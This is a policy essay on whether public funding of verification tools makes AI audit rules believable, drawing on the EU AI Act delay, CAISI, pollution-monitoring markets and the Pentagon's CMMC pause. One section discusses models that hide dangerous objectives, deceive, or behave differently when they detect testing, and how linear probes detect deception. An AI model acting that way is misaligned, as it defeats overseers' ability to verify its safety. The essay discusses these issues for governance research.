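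Research grants are weak signals because governments have many reasons to fund them, including economic growth. Spending on inspectors, enforcement lawyers and trial audits is a stronger signal because it has fewer other uses. It also reduces the later cost of enforcement, so it should raise *q* even if firms learn nothing about the government's intentions. A firm might also look for a budget that continues after the next election.

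### Could funding replace the rules?

Ministers could put off legislation by pointing to their spending as proof that they have dealt with AI safety. Developers who dislike mandates could support grants because they might delay legislation. In the game, this would lower the value of enforcement. If voters came to think the problem was under control and the value fell from 10 to 5, the government would back down even with the infrastructure in place.

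Arbel answers that catalytic measures "foreclose nothing" and work alongside every other approach. He asks whether society is better off with them than without them, and he thinks the current alternative in the United States is very little regulation. His reply is strong if a mandate has no chance of passing, because the funding then cannot displace one.

The reply is weaker where a mandate is possible. Arbel himself writes that as the AI race intensifies, the case for positive incentives gets stronger and the case for traditional regulation gets weaker. Politicians who agree may keep choosing incentives over rules. Abrego and Perroni describe a similar temptation in environmental policy, where governments that can't make believable promises about taxes rely more on subsidies.

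In Arbel's seat belt example, Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, nine years before American law required seat belts in new passenger cars. A safety practice can therefore exist before a rule without preventing it. But Volvo acted for commercial reasons, so we can learn little from it about whether public money weakens the demand for regulation.

Whether early spending makes a later audit rule more believable probably depends on how the funding is designed. Arbel supports a tax credit for safety research, which would require someone to check whether a developer had spent the money on safety or on making its models more capable. He recognises that the two are hard to tell apart, and his proposal includes attestation and audits. The staff who did those checks could later help enforce an audit rule. A medal for safety research, which he also suggests, would give a regulator much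 less to build on.

Governments could reduce the risk of replacement by putting the grants and the audit requirement in one law. A developer that wanted the grants would then have to accept the audit date. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways partly do this by combining funding with a roadmap, although a later government could keep the funding and abandon the roadmap.

### Why developers might not help build the tools

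Building good verification tools usually requires a developer's cooperation, since toolmakers have to test them on real models. But a developer may worry that a better tool will make stricter rules possible. According to economic theory, that prospect gives the developer a reason to withhold cooperation, even if it has nothing to hide.

At a *q* of 0.2, the invented developer declines the audit and faces an expected penalty of $2 million. If infrastructure raises *q* to 0.8, the developer accepts the audit and takes a net loss of $5 million. The infrastructure therefore leaves the developer $3 million worse off, and the developer would be willing to spend almost that much to prevent anyone from building it.

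The government can change this calculation by making the audit less costly. The secure testing tool and the fee subsidy from the earlier example together reduce the developer's loss from an audit to $1 million. This is less than the $2 million penalty it expected at the start, so it gains by cooperating, even though the rule has become more likely to apply. Tools that protect developers' secrets should therefore meet less resistance than tools that only help inspectors.

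Harack suggests other reasons to cooperate. A developer that follows safety rules wants proof that its competitors aren't secretly breaking them. A serious accident at any AI company could also damage the whole industry. Finally, one verification system might let a developer show that it complies with company standards, national law and international agreements. These motives are plausible, but strongest for developers that already expect rules. A developer that hopes to avoid regulation altogether would still prefer that the tools didn't exist.

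One developer's refusal may not matter much if another agrees to help. The greater danger is that all the leading developers refuse, or help only with tools that check things they are happy to reveal.

### Rules that current tests can't check

Infrastructure can't make a rule much cheaper to enforce if no test can show whether a developer has broken it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that AI governance increasingly has this problem. It examines 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks and focuses on seven, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB-53 and Singapore's AI Verify.

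Some argue that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or will not escape human control. But a model that hides a dangerous objective during testing can give exactly the same answers as a model without one.

This limits some rules much more than others. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for measuring bias, checking robustness within set limits or showing that a model has a particular ability, but not for proving that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive people.

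One comparison of seven frameworks looked at the access that each framework's evidence would require and the access that independent evaluators can routinely get. AI Verify came out best because testers can check many of its claims from a model's behaviour. SB-53 came out worst. It kept claims about catastrophic risk but left out the third-party safety determinations in SB-1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

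The argument about hidden objectives is stronger than the ranking of laws because it follows from the logic of testing. The ranking depends on judgements about what each law requires and what access an evaluator should be able to get. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 frameworks against their original texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

If they are right, firms may reasonably believe one part of a law and ignore another. A regulator could easily prove that a developer had failed to run a required test, so enforcing that duty might lower the regulator's payoff in the game by 6 points. The regulator might have to defend disputed evidence in court to prove that a model had a hidden objective, so enforcing that duty might still lower its payoff by 14. A developer could then put *q* at 0.8 for the first duty and 0.2 for the second.

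Public money could help by paying for tests of models' internal activity. One such test is a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to that activity while the model writes an answer. In a study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe applied to 100,000 responses would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones and also flag about 1,000 honest ones. A regulator could use the flags to decide what to investigate, but they would be poor grounds for a fine because most would be false.

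Seth and Sankarapu want to try such methods in a voluntary pilot. A developer would supply a probe and two other kinds of internal evidence for a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. An outside verifier would set minimum thresholds in advance, repeat the analysis inside secure hardware and publish the result even if it didn't support the claim. They think probes and smaller versions of one other test are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The full procedure is not yet feasible on models with more than 405 billion parameters.

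If the pilot fails, they recommend that governments narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. A government could also base the rule on the audit itself by requiring developers to give an accredited auditor specified access and to publish the report. Inspectors could check whether a developer had done this even if the auditor could not rule out a hidden objective.

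## Have rules held where the means of checking came first?

Pollution rules have held where reliable monitors were running and their readings triggered a fixed penalty. Where a regulator had the readings but could not use them to penalize anyone, researchers found no clear change in what factories did. The two AI cases are less encouraging. The European Union postponed the main duties in its AI Act when the standards for meeting them were late, and the United States kept its testing institute but changed its job.

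| | EU AI Act | US AI Safety Institute | US acid rain programme | Gujarat emissions market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the means of checking | Firms and governments, for different parts | The federal government | Power companies bought the monitors | Factories bought the monitors; the regulator and researchers built the rest |
| When it was ready | Not by the first deadline | Before any audit rule existed | Before the limits took effect | Before the market opened, after years of work |
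| What firms could expect | A delay, once the Commission had proposed one | Voluntary testing | An automatic penalty | No penalty from monitor readings at first, then automatic fines |
| Was the rule enforced on time? | No, lawmakers moved the dates | There was no audit rule to enforce | Yes | Yes, from the first trading period |

The row on expectations is inferred from what governments had announced or done, because none of these accounts includes a survey of firms' beliefs. Four cases chosen for their contrasts cannot establish a general effect. They also provide only indirect evidence about the effect of early public spending, since firms bought the monitors in both pollution cases.

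### Europe's missing standards

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, and a year later for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

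The Act describes the duties in general terms and relies on technical standards to turn them into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. A company that meets one of these "harmonised" standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the work by April 2025, and they missed the date. Some systems also need a certificate from a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority, and a country without a working authority cannot approve any assessors.

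By March 2026, there were delays in naming national authorities and in publishing the standards and compliance tools, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). The Commission had already proposed postponing the high-risk duties on 19 November 2025. The final law postponing them was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the first of these duties would have started. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, which is 16 and 12 months later than planned.

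The official reason for the postponement was that companies should have the standards and guidelines before they have to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The lack of standards explains the longer delay better than the lack of assessors does, because under the Act most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems check their own compliance. Outside assessors matter mainly for AI in products and for some biometric systems, so the postponement is only partly about audits.

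Lobbying, rather than late standards, could explain the delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The Commission said there would be no pause, then proposed a delay four months later. Niestadt also gives two aims for the proposal, fixing problems with implementation and reducing the regulatory burden, and only the first depends on late standards.

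Several details support the official reason. The same law banned more uses of AI and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review also warns companies not to mistake the law for a broad pause. Lawmakers who only wanted to please industry would have had little reason to add bans. But pressure from companies may explain why lawmakers postponed the duties when they had other options. The Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if standards are late. Regulators could also have kept the date and been lenient with companies that had made an honest effort. The late standards probably gave lawmakers a good reason for a delay that many companies already wanted, but the published reasons do not show how much the late standards and the pressure from companies each mattered.

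Lawmakers removed one bad incentive from the Commission's plan by fixing the dates when the duties start. The Commission wanted the duties to start soon after it had confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible start dates. Industry experts write much of the content of technical standards, so companies that disliked the duties could have gained by slowing that work. With fixed dates, late standards no longer delay the duties automatically.

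A company that spent heavily in 2025 to be ready for August 2026 paid for compliance well before it had to, while one that waited saved the money. Other companies will have noticed, and they may assign a lower probability of enforcement, *q*, to December 2027 than they once did to August 2026. But enforcement should be easier by then if the standards are finished. If lawmakers postpone the duties again even with finished standards, they will not be able to plausibly blame a lack of tools.

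### An American tester with a new purpose

The United States had a government body to test AI models but no rule requiring audits. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created within NIST to test models and write guidance, stayed open.

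On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems, compare American AI with that of rival countries, and represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

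Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, welcomed the fact that the institute had kept its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation and found the announcement's language somewhat contradictory. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still testing for safety and vulnerabilities.

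The later record supports both readings. The centre kept testing models and signed agreements with more developers, but it later stopped publishing its research. The institute's taskforce on national security risks, set up with experts from departments such as Defense and Energy, also continued under the new name. By May 2026, it included people from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

The testing capacity probably survived because governments with very different aims could use it. Staff who can tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon are as valuable to a government that wants to protect military secrets or keep ahead of China as to one that wants compulsory audits. For the same reason, a developer can infer little from the capacity about whether audits will become compulsory. In the enforcement game, sincere and insincere governments would both pay for it,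 so *q* should hardly change.

It also mattered how easily the government could change the institute's purpose. Lutnick changed it with an announcement, while the EU needed eight months of public lawmaking to move its dates. If Congress had written the institute's duties and budget into law, he would have had to persuade Congress to change them.

A future administration that wanted an audit rule would still have trained testers, working contacts in several agencies and developers used to handing over models. It would have less to build on for the rest of an audit, because testing a model for dangerous abilities gives officials little practice in checking how a company approves releases or in defending a published finding that the company disputes.

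### Sulphur monitors at American power stations

In 1990, the US Congress put the monitors, limits and penalties for its acid rain programme into a single law, which amended the Clean Air Act to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. Each station received tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. The law also made owners install monitors that measured emissions continuously. The first group of stations, which included the dirtiest, had to have monitors by November 1993, more than a year before their limits took effect in January 1995.

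Enforcement needed little judgement, and nearly every station complied. After each year, the Environmental Protection Agency compared a station's emissions with its allowances. A station that had emitted too much owed $2,000 per excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and had to surrender future allowances to cover the excess. In the early years, an allowance cost less than a tenth of the fine, so breaking the rule on purpose made no sense. A station also could not gain by letting its monitor fail, because the agency filled long gaps in the data with high estimates.

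Complying also cost less than many had feared. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, note that allowance prices fell at the start of the programme, as they later did in an Indian market where firms seem to have overestimated their costs. Lower costs would have weakened any campaign to relax the limits. Some of the saving came from cheaper rail transport, which made low-sulphur coal affordable for more power stations, rather than from the monitors.

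This case shows that a government can enforce a limit on schedule when monitors and automatic penalties arrive together. It does not show that having the monitors first made the limit believable, because Congress had already passed the limit when it ordered the monitors. Power companies bought the equipment themselves because a binding rule was coming. This suggests that a government that can make a firm legal commitment may not need to subsidise AI verification tools, provided that companies can already buy tools that work. Sulphur monitors met that condition in 1990, but the hardware checks needed for the strongest AI audits do not meet it yet.

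### Monitors alone in Gujarat

Two experiments in Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat, India, provide stronger evidence because researchers randomly assigned factories to different arrangements. Most of the factories were textile plants that burned coal or similar fuels. Indian rules typically limited the concentration of particles in a plant's chimney gas to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and inspectors occasionally took samples by hand.

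In 2014, India's central pollution board began telling plants in 17 industries to install continuous pollution monitors, long before regulators could use the readings as evidence. Periodic manual measurements remained the only legally approved method, according to CEEW, an Indian think tank. Regulators could inspect a plant because of a monitor's reading, but they could not penalize it on that reading alone.

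The first experiment tested the effect of monitors under those conditions. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) compared 141 plants that had to install monitors early with 139 that could wait. Each device cost the plant about $2,800–$4,200. By June 2019, 97% of the early plants for which the researchers had connection data were sending readings to the regulator, while none of the plants that could wait were.

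From March 2018, the regulator used the readings to send automatic weekly messages to the five plants with the worst emissions above the limit. A plant that stayed among the five received a letter, then a meeting, and after four weeks a visit from an inspector. If the inspector's own sample showed a violation, the regulator could act on it and eventually close the plant.

At the end of the experiment, samples showed no detectable difference between the two groups. In one analysis, the early plants emitted about 20 milligrams per cubic metre less on average, against an overall mean of 185, but the margin of error was about 56 milligrams in either direction. Another analysis, which gives less weight to a few very dirty plants, is more informative. Its estimate was close to zero, and its margin of error would rule out a fall of more than about 14%, though a modest benefit is still possible.

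About 40% of the comparison plants had also installed a monitor by then, although they were not sending data to the regulator. If having a monitor made a plant more careful, the experiment would have understated the effect. Greenstone and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that monitors alone had no effect on emissions. In their 2020 report they called the effect unclear, which fits the numbers better.

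The rollout also showed that an automatic tool can err in its owner's favour. Each monitor had to be calibrated against a sample taken by hand. In 2017, the regulator found that monitors calibrated by the plants themselves consistently read low. Independent calibration showed that true emissions were much higher.

### Monitors with a binding market

The second experiment began in 2019 and gave the readings legal force for some plants. The regulator first assigned 342 plants at random, then removed those that had closed or ran only seasonally, which left 318. All of them had to install monitors, so the two groups differed in the rules they faced:

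| | Control plants | Plants in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 156 | 162 |
| Continuous monitor | Yes | Yes |
| What the rule limited | The concentration of particles in chimney gas | The total weight of particles, covered by permits |
| Evidence for a penalty | A sample taken during an inspection | The monitor's readings |
| Penalty | Up to closure, but rare and hard to predict | A fixed fine for each excess kilogram |

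The market worked in periods of about a month:

1. The regulator set a cap on the total weight of particles that all the plants in the market could emit. Each permit covered one kilogram.
2. It gave plants 80% of the permits for free, based on the size of their boilers and heaters, and offered the rest at auction.
3. Plants traded permits with one another, mainly in weekly auctions.
4. After the period ended, plants had a week to buy any permits they still needed.
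5. The regulator fined a plant 200 rupees for each kilogram it could not cover and took the money from a deposit that the plant had paid in advance.

Permits sold for 5 to 16 rupees, so the fine was at least 12 times the price of a permit. If a monitor stopped sending data, the regulator replaced the missing readings with estimates that became harsher as the gaps grew. Plants also had two practice periods with pretend money before the real market opened in September 2019.

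The regulator enforced the rule from the first period, when two plants did not hold enough permits. One paid its fine and topped up its deposit. The other had emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for only 1,456 and had never paid the deposit, so the regulator ordered it to close. It reopened two weeks later, after paying the deposit and a fine of 652,000 rupees.

Over ten periods, interrupted by a long COVID-19 shutdown, plants held enough permits 99% of the time. After the shutdown, the regulator gave extra permits to some plants whose monitors were missing data from the closure. Without those permits, the figure is 97%. Before the market, only 66% of the same plants had met the concentration limit. The figures from before and during the market measure compliance with different rules, so comparing emissions is more useful. Using data from 292 plants, Greenstone and colleagues estimate that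 plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than control plants, depending on how missing readings are treated. They also estimate that the market cut the cost of reaching a given level of emissions by 11%.

Both groups had monitors, so monitors alone cannot explain the gap. Greenstone and colleagues believe that plants complied because the fines were immediate and left the regulator no discretion. That is reasonable, but the experiment did not vary the fines separately. The regulator also tightened the market's monthly cap from 280 tonnes to 170 in the first few periods, after better data showed that the cap was too high and low permit prices showed that compliance was cheap. The fall in emissions therefore came partly from a stricter rule and partly from better compliance.

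No group had the market without monitors, because the regulator needed a continuous record to add up each plant's kilograms. This particular rule therefore required monitors, but they did not change behaviour much until the rule existed.

Building the means of checking took years. The researchers proposed emissions markets to Indian regulators in 2010, a national panel drafted technical standards for the monitors in 2013, and Gujarat issued the market's rules in June 2019. In 2016, a company would have seen standards, equipment and official interest, but would have been right to expect no fines for another three years. The rule stayed in place after the trial, and the regulator extended the market to the control plants.

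### What carries over to AI

Unlike particle emissions, AI safety has no settled unit of measurement. A regulator can weigh the particles from two chimneys, add them together and charge for each kilogram. It can also check a monitor against an accepted method. In the 2020 report, Greenstone and colleagues compared 967 monitor readings with samples taken by hand and found that the two were closely correlated. An AI evaluator can count how often a model helps with a simulated cyberattack, but another evaluator might choose different tasks and get a different count, and no accepted reference test exists to settle which is right. A government therefore cannot cap the total risk from AI models, or let developers trade it, as Gujarat did with particles.

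It could still attach fixed penalties to duties that are easy to measure, such as filing an audit report by a certain date or giving the auditor a listed set of documents. The amount of computing power a developer uses is perhaps the closest equivalent to a chimney reading. But it measures a project's size rather than its danger, and a developer may be able to build a dangerous model with less computing power.

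A chimney monitor also runs all the time, whereas most AI evaluations, like the old inspections, cover a limited period, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Continuous records of training and use would solve part of this problem, but someone other than the developer would have to check their accuracy. Gujarat's faulty calibrations show the risk of leaving that check to the firm, and a separate experiment with the state's pollution auditors raises the same concern about who pays the checker.

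Several features of the Surat market would be simple to copy. Developers could have a practice audit without penalties, just as the plants practiced with pretend money. If a developer failed to provide a record, the auditor could assume the worst about its contents. The government could collect a deposit before the deadline and deduct a fixed amount for a missing audit, which would be easier than suing for a fine or halting sales.

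The size of the penalty matters too. In the invented example, the developer faces a $10 million penalty for avoiding a $9 million audit, so its doubts about enforcement strongly affect its decision. In Surat, the fine was at least 12 times the price of a permit. A penalty 12 times the cost of the audit would be $108 million. Sales and liability gains already cover $4 million of the audit's cost, so the expected penalty would have to exceed only the remaining $5 million. The developer would therefore accept the audit at any *q* above about 0.05 (5 ÷ 108), well below its present estimate of 0.2.

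A larger penalty can backfire if it makes the government reluctant to act. Gujarat's old rules let the regulator close a plant, but closure was so costly that the regulator seldom used it. The market's fine was large compared with the price of a permit but only a small fraction of a plant's sales. Even the plant that paid 652,000 rupees lost only about $9,000, while plants in the market averaged around $13 million in annual sales. A similar AI penalty would cost a developer far more than the audit without threatening its survival.

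Surat's regulator could also punish one plant as a warning to others, because the market had more than 150 other plants and few people outside the punished plant would have noticed a two-week closure. Suspending one of the handful of leading AI developers for two weeks would disrupt far more people.

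## Can governments create demand by buying only audited systems?

A government can create demand for audits by buying only audited systems if its business is worth more to a firm than the audit costs, and if firms believe the requirement will last. Convincing firms that it will last is hard even for a buyer with enormous spending power. In July 2026, the US defence department suspended a requirement for independent cybersecurity certificates four months before it was due to start.

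### What a government contract is worth to a firm

If governments buy only audited systems, a firm can gain more sales by accepting an audit. For the developer in the earlier example, the costs of an audit exceed its benefits by $3 million. If the developer keeps 20% of its sales as profit, gaining more than $15 million in government contracts would make the audit worthwhile.

The same contract can affect two firms very differently. Suppose a specialist supplier and a large developer would each lose $30 million of government sales if they refused an audit. The auditor charges each firm $2 million. Staff time, delay and exposure cost each firm another 0.5% of the sales of whatever product the auditor examines, because a late release or a leaked secret affects every customer of that product. These figures are invented and leave out liability, penalties and other customers' reactions.

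| | Specialist supplier ($ million) | Large developer ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | 60 | 3,000 |
| Government sales at stake | 30 | 30 |
| Government share of sales | 50% | 1% |
| Profit at stake (20%) | 6 | 6 |
| Auditor's fee | 2 | 2 |
| Staff, delay and exposure | 0.3 | 15 |
| **Result of accepting** | **+3.7** | **−11** |

The specialist accepts the audit, and the developer gives up the contract. The developer would submit its whole product to an audit only if more than $85 million in sales to the government depended on it.

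The developer could more cheaply build a separate version for government and have only that version audited. If the separate version costs $1 million to build and maintain, and the delay and exposure affect only the $30 million of government sales, the developer comes out about $2.9 million ahead. The government gets an audited product, but everyone else still uses an unaudited one. The condition would have to cover the underlying model and the company's release procedures, as well as the product delivered, to prevent this.

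The timing of the audit also affects whether firms bid. If firms need an audit before they can bid, and the specialist has a one-in-three chance of winning, its expected profit of $2 million is less than its costs of $2.3 million, so it would not bid. A government could let the winner complete the audit after the award but before delivery, so that losing bidders pay nothing. But the government would then have to wait for the audit, and start again if the winner failed.

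### The Pentagon's certificates

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, concerns sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, held by defence contractors. Many contracts already required companies to protect this information according to a NIST standard, and CMMC was meant to check that they did.

| Date | What the department did or planned |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Announced the programme |
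| 2021 | Cut the certification levels from five to three and allowed more self-assessment |
| 10 November 2025 | Began Phase 1, in which contractors assess themselves |
| 13 July 2026 | Suspended Phase 2 and later phases |
| 3 September 2026 | Told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments |
| 10 November 2026 | Original start of Phase 2, in which outside assessors would have certified many contractors |

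The CMMC programme's third phase would have added government-led assessments for some contractors in 2027, with full implementation in 2028, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026).

The planned requirement created demand before it took effect. KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* (2026) reports that outside assessors had issued 1,074 Level 2 certificates by around the end of March. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) reports a total of 1,717 by the end of June, a rise of 60% in three months. June's increase was the largest in any month since the phased rollout began. Both companies sell services to contractors, but they had little reason to misreport the programme's own counts.

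The department gave cost as its main reason for stopping. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the defence department, blames "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. The US Small Business Administration estimated the cost at about $593,800 for a company that needed an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that could assess itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained* (2026). At a congressional hearing in November, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, for preparation, repairs and the assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

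Most of this money probably doesn't go to the assessor. The gap between the agency's two estimates is about $205,000, so if the two groups of companies were otherwise alike, the outside check would account for roughly a third of the higher figure. The rest would be security work and documentation. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, relaying an investigation by Federal News Network, reports that in 997 responses to the department's request for comments, contractors and others often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information needed protection. Some also complained about assessors' fees.

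Contractors must still do the security work while the check is suspended, so the suspension should save them less than the headline figures. It saves more for a company that had been neglecting that work. Developers could make the same complaint about the cost of an AI audit condition if it forced them to do safety work they had already promised, because they might count that work as part of the audit's cost.

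### Were there too few assessors?

Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, said there were not enough assessors to do all the evaluations needed by November (*War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). IBTimes UK reports about 100 approved assessors for more than 120,000 small contractors. The 100 appear to be organisations rather than people, since KLC Consulting counted 103 authorised organisations and 759 certified assessors.

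Summit 7 disagrees. It calculated that assessors could have issued more than 2,900 certificates by July and concluded that contractors weren't ready. Both claims can be true, because assessors could have had spare capacity in the spring and still faced a queue they couldn't clear once the rule applied. Even if they had issued all 2,900 in the eight months since Phase 1 began, they would have needed more than 25 years at that rate to reach 120,000 companies. Not every company would have needed a certificate in the first November, though, because the requirement was to enter contracts gradually.

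The two problems also reinforce each other. An assessment business has little reason to hire until contractors book appointments, and contractors have little reason to book until they are sure the rule will apply. Six years of announcements and revisions gave them reason to wait. This is the coordination problem from the enforcement game, and in this case the government backed down. The shortage of assessors was one cause, but the administration had also made faster weapons production a priority and might have relaxed the rule anyway.

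Tomei and colleagues argue that market mechanisms such as procurement have an advantage over regulation because their enforcement is built in. CMMC gives reason to doubt this. An agency doesn't have to go to court to refuse a contract, but if it refuses, it has to do without the supplier. Suppliers know that a buyer that needs weapons quickly has a strong reason to waive its own condition.

The suspension, like Europe's postponement, benefited companies that had waited, so contractors may be less likely to expect enforcement if the department tries again. Hive Systems wrote at the end of October that the department's task force had discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form, but the department had not approved this.

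Some demand seems to have outlasted the suspension. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of contractors by Redspin, a company that carries out CMMC assessments. Of the respondents, 78.2% were still working towards certification or already had an outside certificate, and 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. Redspin profits from continued demand, and companies that care about certification were probably more likely to answer.

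The survey's figures on large contractors point to a more durable effect. These companies pass requirements on to their subcontractors, and only 23.3% of them said they were relaxing the demand for Phase 2 certificates. Another 39.5% hadn't decided. A government requirement can therefore become a private one that lasts for a time after the government drops it. An AI equivalent would be a bank or hospital group that started asking for audits because its government contracts required them, and kept asking after that requirement ended.

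### Cloud services and small suppliers

FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, began in 2011. A cloud company hires an accredited outside assessor, and an agency reviews the evidence and decides whether to authorise the service. Other agencies can then reuse that work instead of starting again. Authorisation could take a year or more and cost a company from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million, but one assessment could help it sell to many agencies.

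Agencies did not always follow the rule. In a 2019 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, 15 of 24 agencies said they sometimes used cloud services without going through FedRAMP. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in 2022, so abolishing it would be harder for a later administration than suspending CMMC's third-party phase was.

FedRAMP also reaches companies that don't sell to the government directly. A defence contractor that stores protected information with an outside cloud provider may have to ensure the provider meets an equivalent standard. The US Justice Department accused the aerospace contractor ILC Dover and a related company of failing to do so, among other things, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

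In 2025, FedRAMP began testing a faster process that relies more on automated evidence, and it prioritized AI chat services for federal workers. The change makes it easier for agencies to buy AI but creates no demand for AI safety audits. FedRAMP assessors examine such things as who can access a service and how its operator responds to a break-in, so a chatbot could pass even if it readily helped users plan a cyberattack.

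Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme sets a much lower bar. It covers five basic protections, including firewalls and prompt software updates. For the standard certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside body checks the answers. The "Plus" version adds hands-on technical tests. The government launched the scheme in June 2014 and began requiring a certificate for some central government contracts that October.

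The two dates are only four months apart, which leaves hardly any earlier uptake for comparison. Later growth could have come from contracts, insurers, publicity or fear of attacks. Only a small minority of British businesses hold a certificate, so the condition hasn't made the scheme normal for companies that don't sell to the state.

The government has also funded free expert help for some small organisations, including charities and firms in sensitive fields such as AI. This help suits Cyber Essentials because a few days of advice may cover most of the work. A similar grant would pay for only a small part of a frontier developer's audit.

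The UK government has reported 92% fewer insurance claims from organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls, which suggests that the controls work. However, careful companies are more likely both to get a certificate and to avoid attacks, so the scheme may not account for the full difference. AI audits don't yet have even this sort of evidence to persuade a sceptical buyer.

### What public buyers have asked of AI suppliers

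American guidance issued in 2025 asks agencies to check how they use AI, but it doesn't make developers accept an independent audit. The White House budget office set out the main requirements in three memoranda:

- M-25-21, from April 2025, covers "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits or medical care. Agencies must test the system before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards, with a deadline of April 2026 for putting these practices in place. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them for a particular use.
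- M-25-22, also from April 2025, concerns purchases. It tells agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and risks, and to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor.
- M-26-04, from December 2025, tells agencies to obtain documents about the large language models they buy, such as summaries of a model's training and limits. Its purpose is to enforce an executive order against ideological bias in AI.

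All three could make an audit easier, because a developer that has to document its model and accept monitoring has already done some of the preparation. But the agency is checking its own use of the product, and much of its evidence comes from the seller. None of the memoranda requires an outsider to examine how the developer tests its models or decides to release them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, comes closer. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI, in areas such as healthcare and hiring, must give preference to certified products. Companies that offer such AI must try to get it certified in advance. The act also encourages private organisations to verify and certify that AI systems are safe and reliable, and lets the science ministry support this work, including with financial help for small firms seeking certification.

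The Act therefore combines push and pull funding, but a preference for certified products gives firms a weaker incentive than a requirement would. If a certificate raised the specialist's chance of winning the $30 million contract by ten percentage points, it would add $600,000 in expected profit, far less than the $2.3 million cost of an audit. The preference could be enough if there were several similar contracts a year or if certificates were much cheaper. But a cheap certificate may require little scrutiny, so the number of certified products will be hard to interpret unless the government also publishes what the certifiers examined.

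### Who would still bid?

The Pentagon's experience lends some support to the objection that an audit condition drives suppliers away. Small aerospace and defence firms told Reuters that high costs and long waits for assessors were making them reconsider military work (CNA, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, 2026). More than half of those who answered the department's request for comments supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). But both groups had an interest in cheaper rules, and suppliers who complain about a rule may still bid. Neither source gives the number of bids before and after the rule.

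Fixed costs also favour established companies. The $2 million fee in the invented example is 3.3% of the specialist's annual sales and less than 0.1% of the large developer's. The specialist still accepts the audit requirement because it already depends on government. A start-up with no government customers has to pay before it knows whether it will win any, so the requirement may protect existing suppliers from competition.

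Governments can reduce both problems without dropping the audit. Most small AI suppliers build products on models from a few large developers. An agency could accept a single audit of the underlying model for all the products that use it, as FedRAMP lets agencies reuse an assessment, and ask each small supplier only for evidence about what it added. Requiring audits only for systems that could do serious harm would also help. Contractors made a similar point in November when they asked the Pentagon to mark sensitive information more precisely, so that fewer of their systems would need protection.

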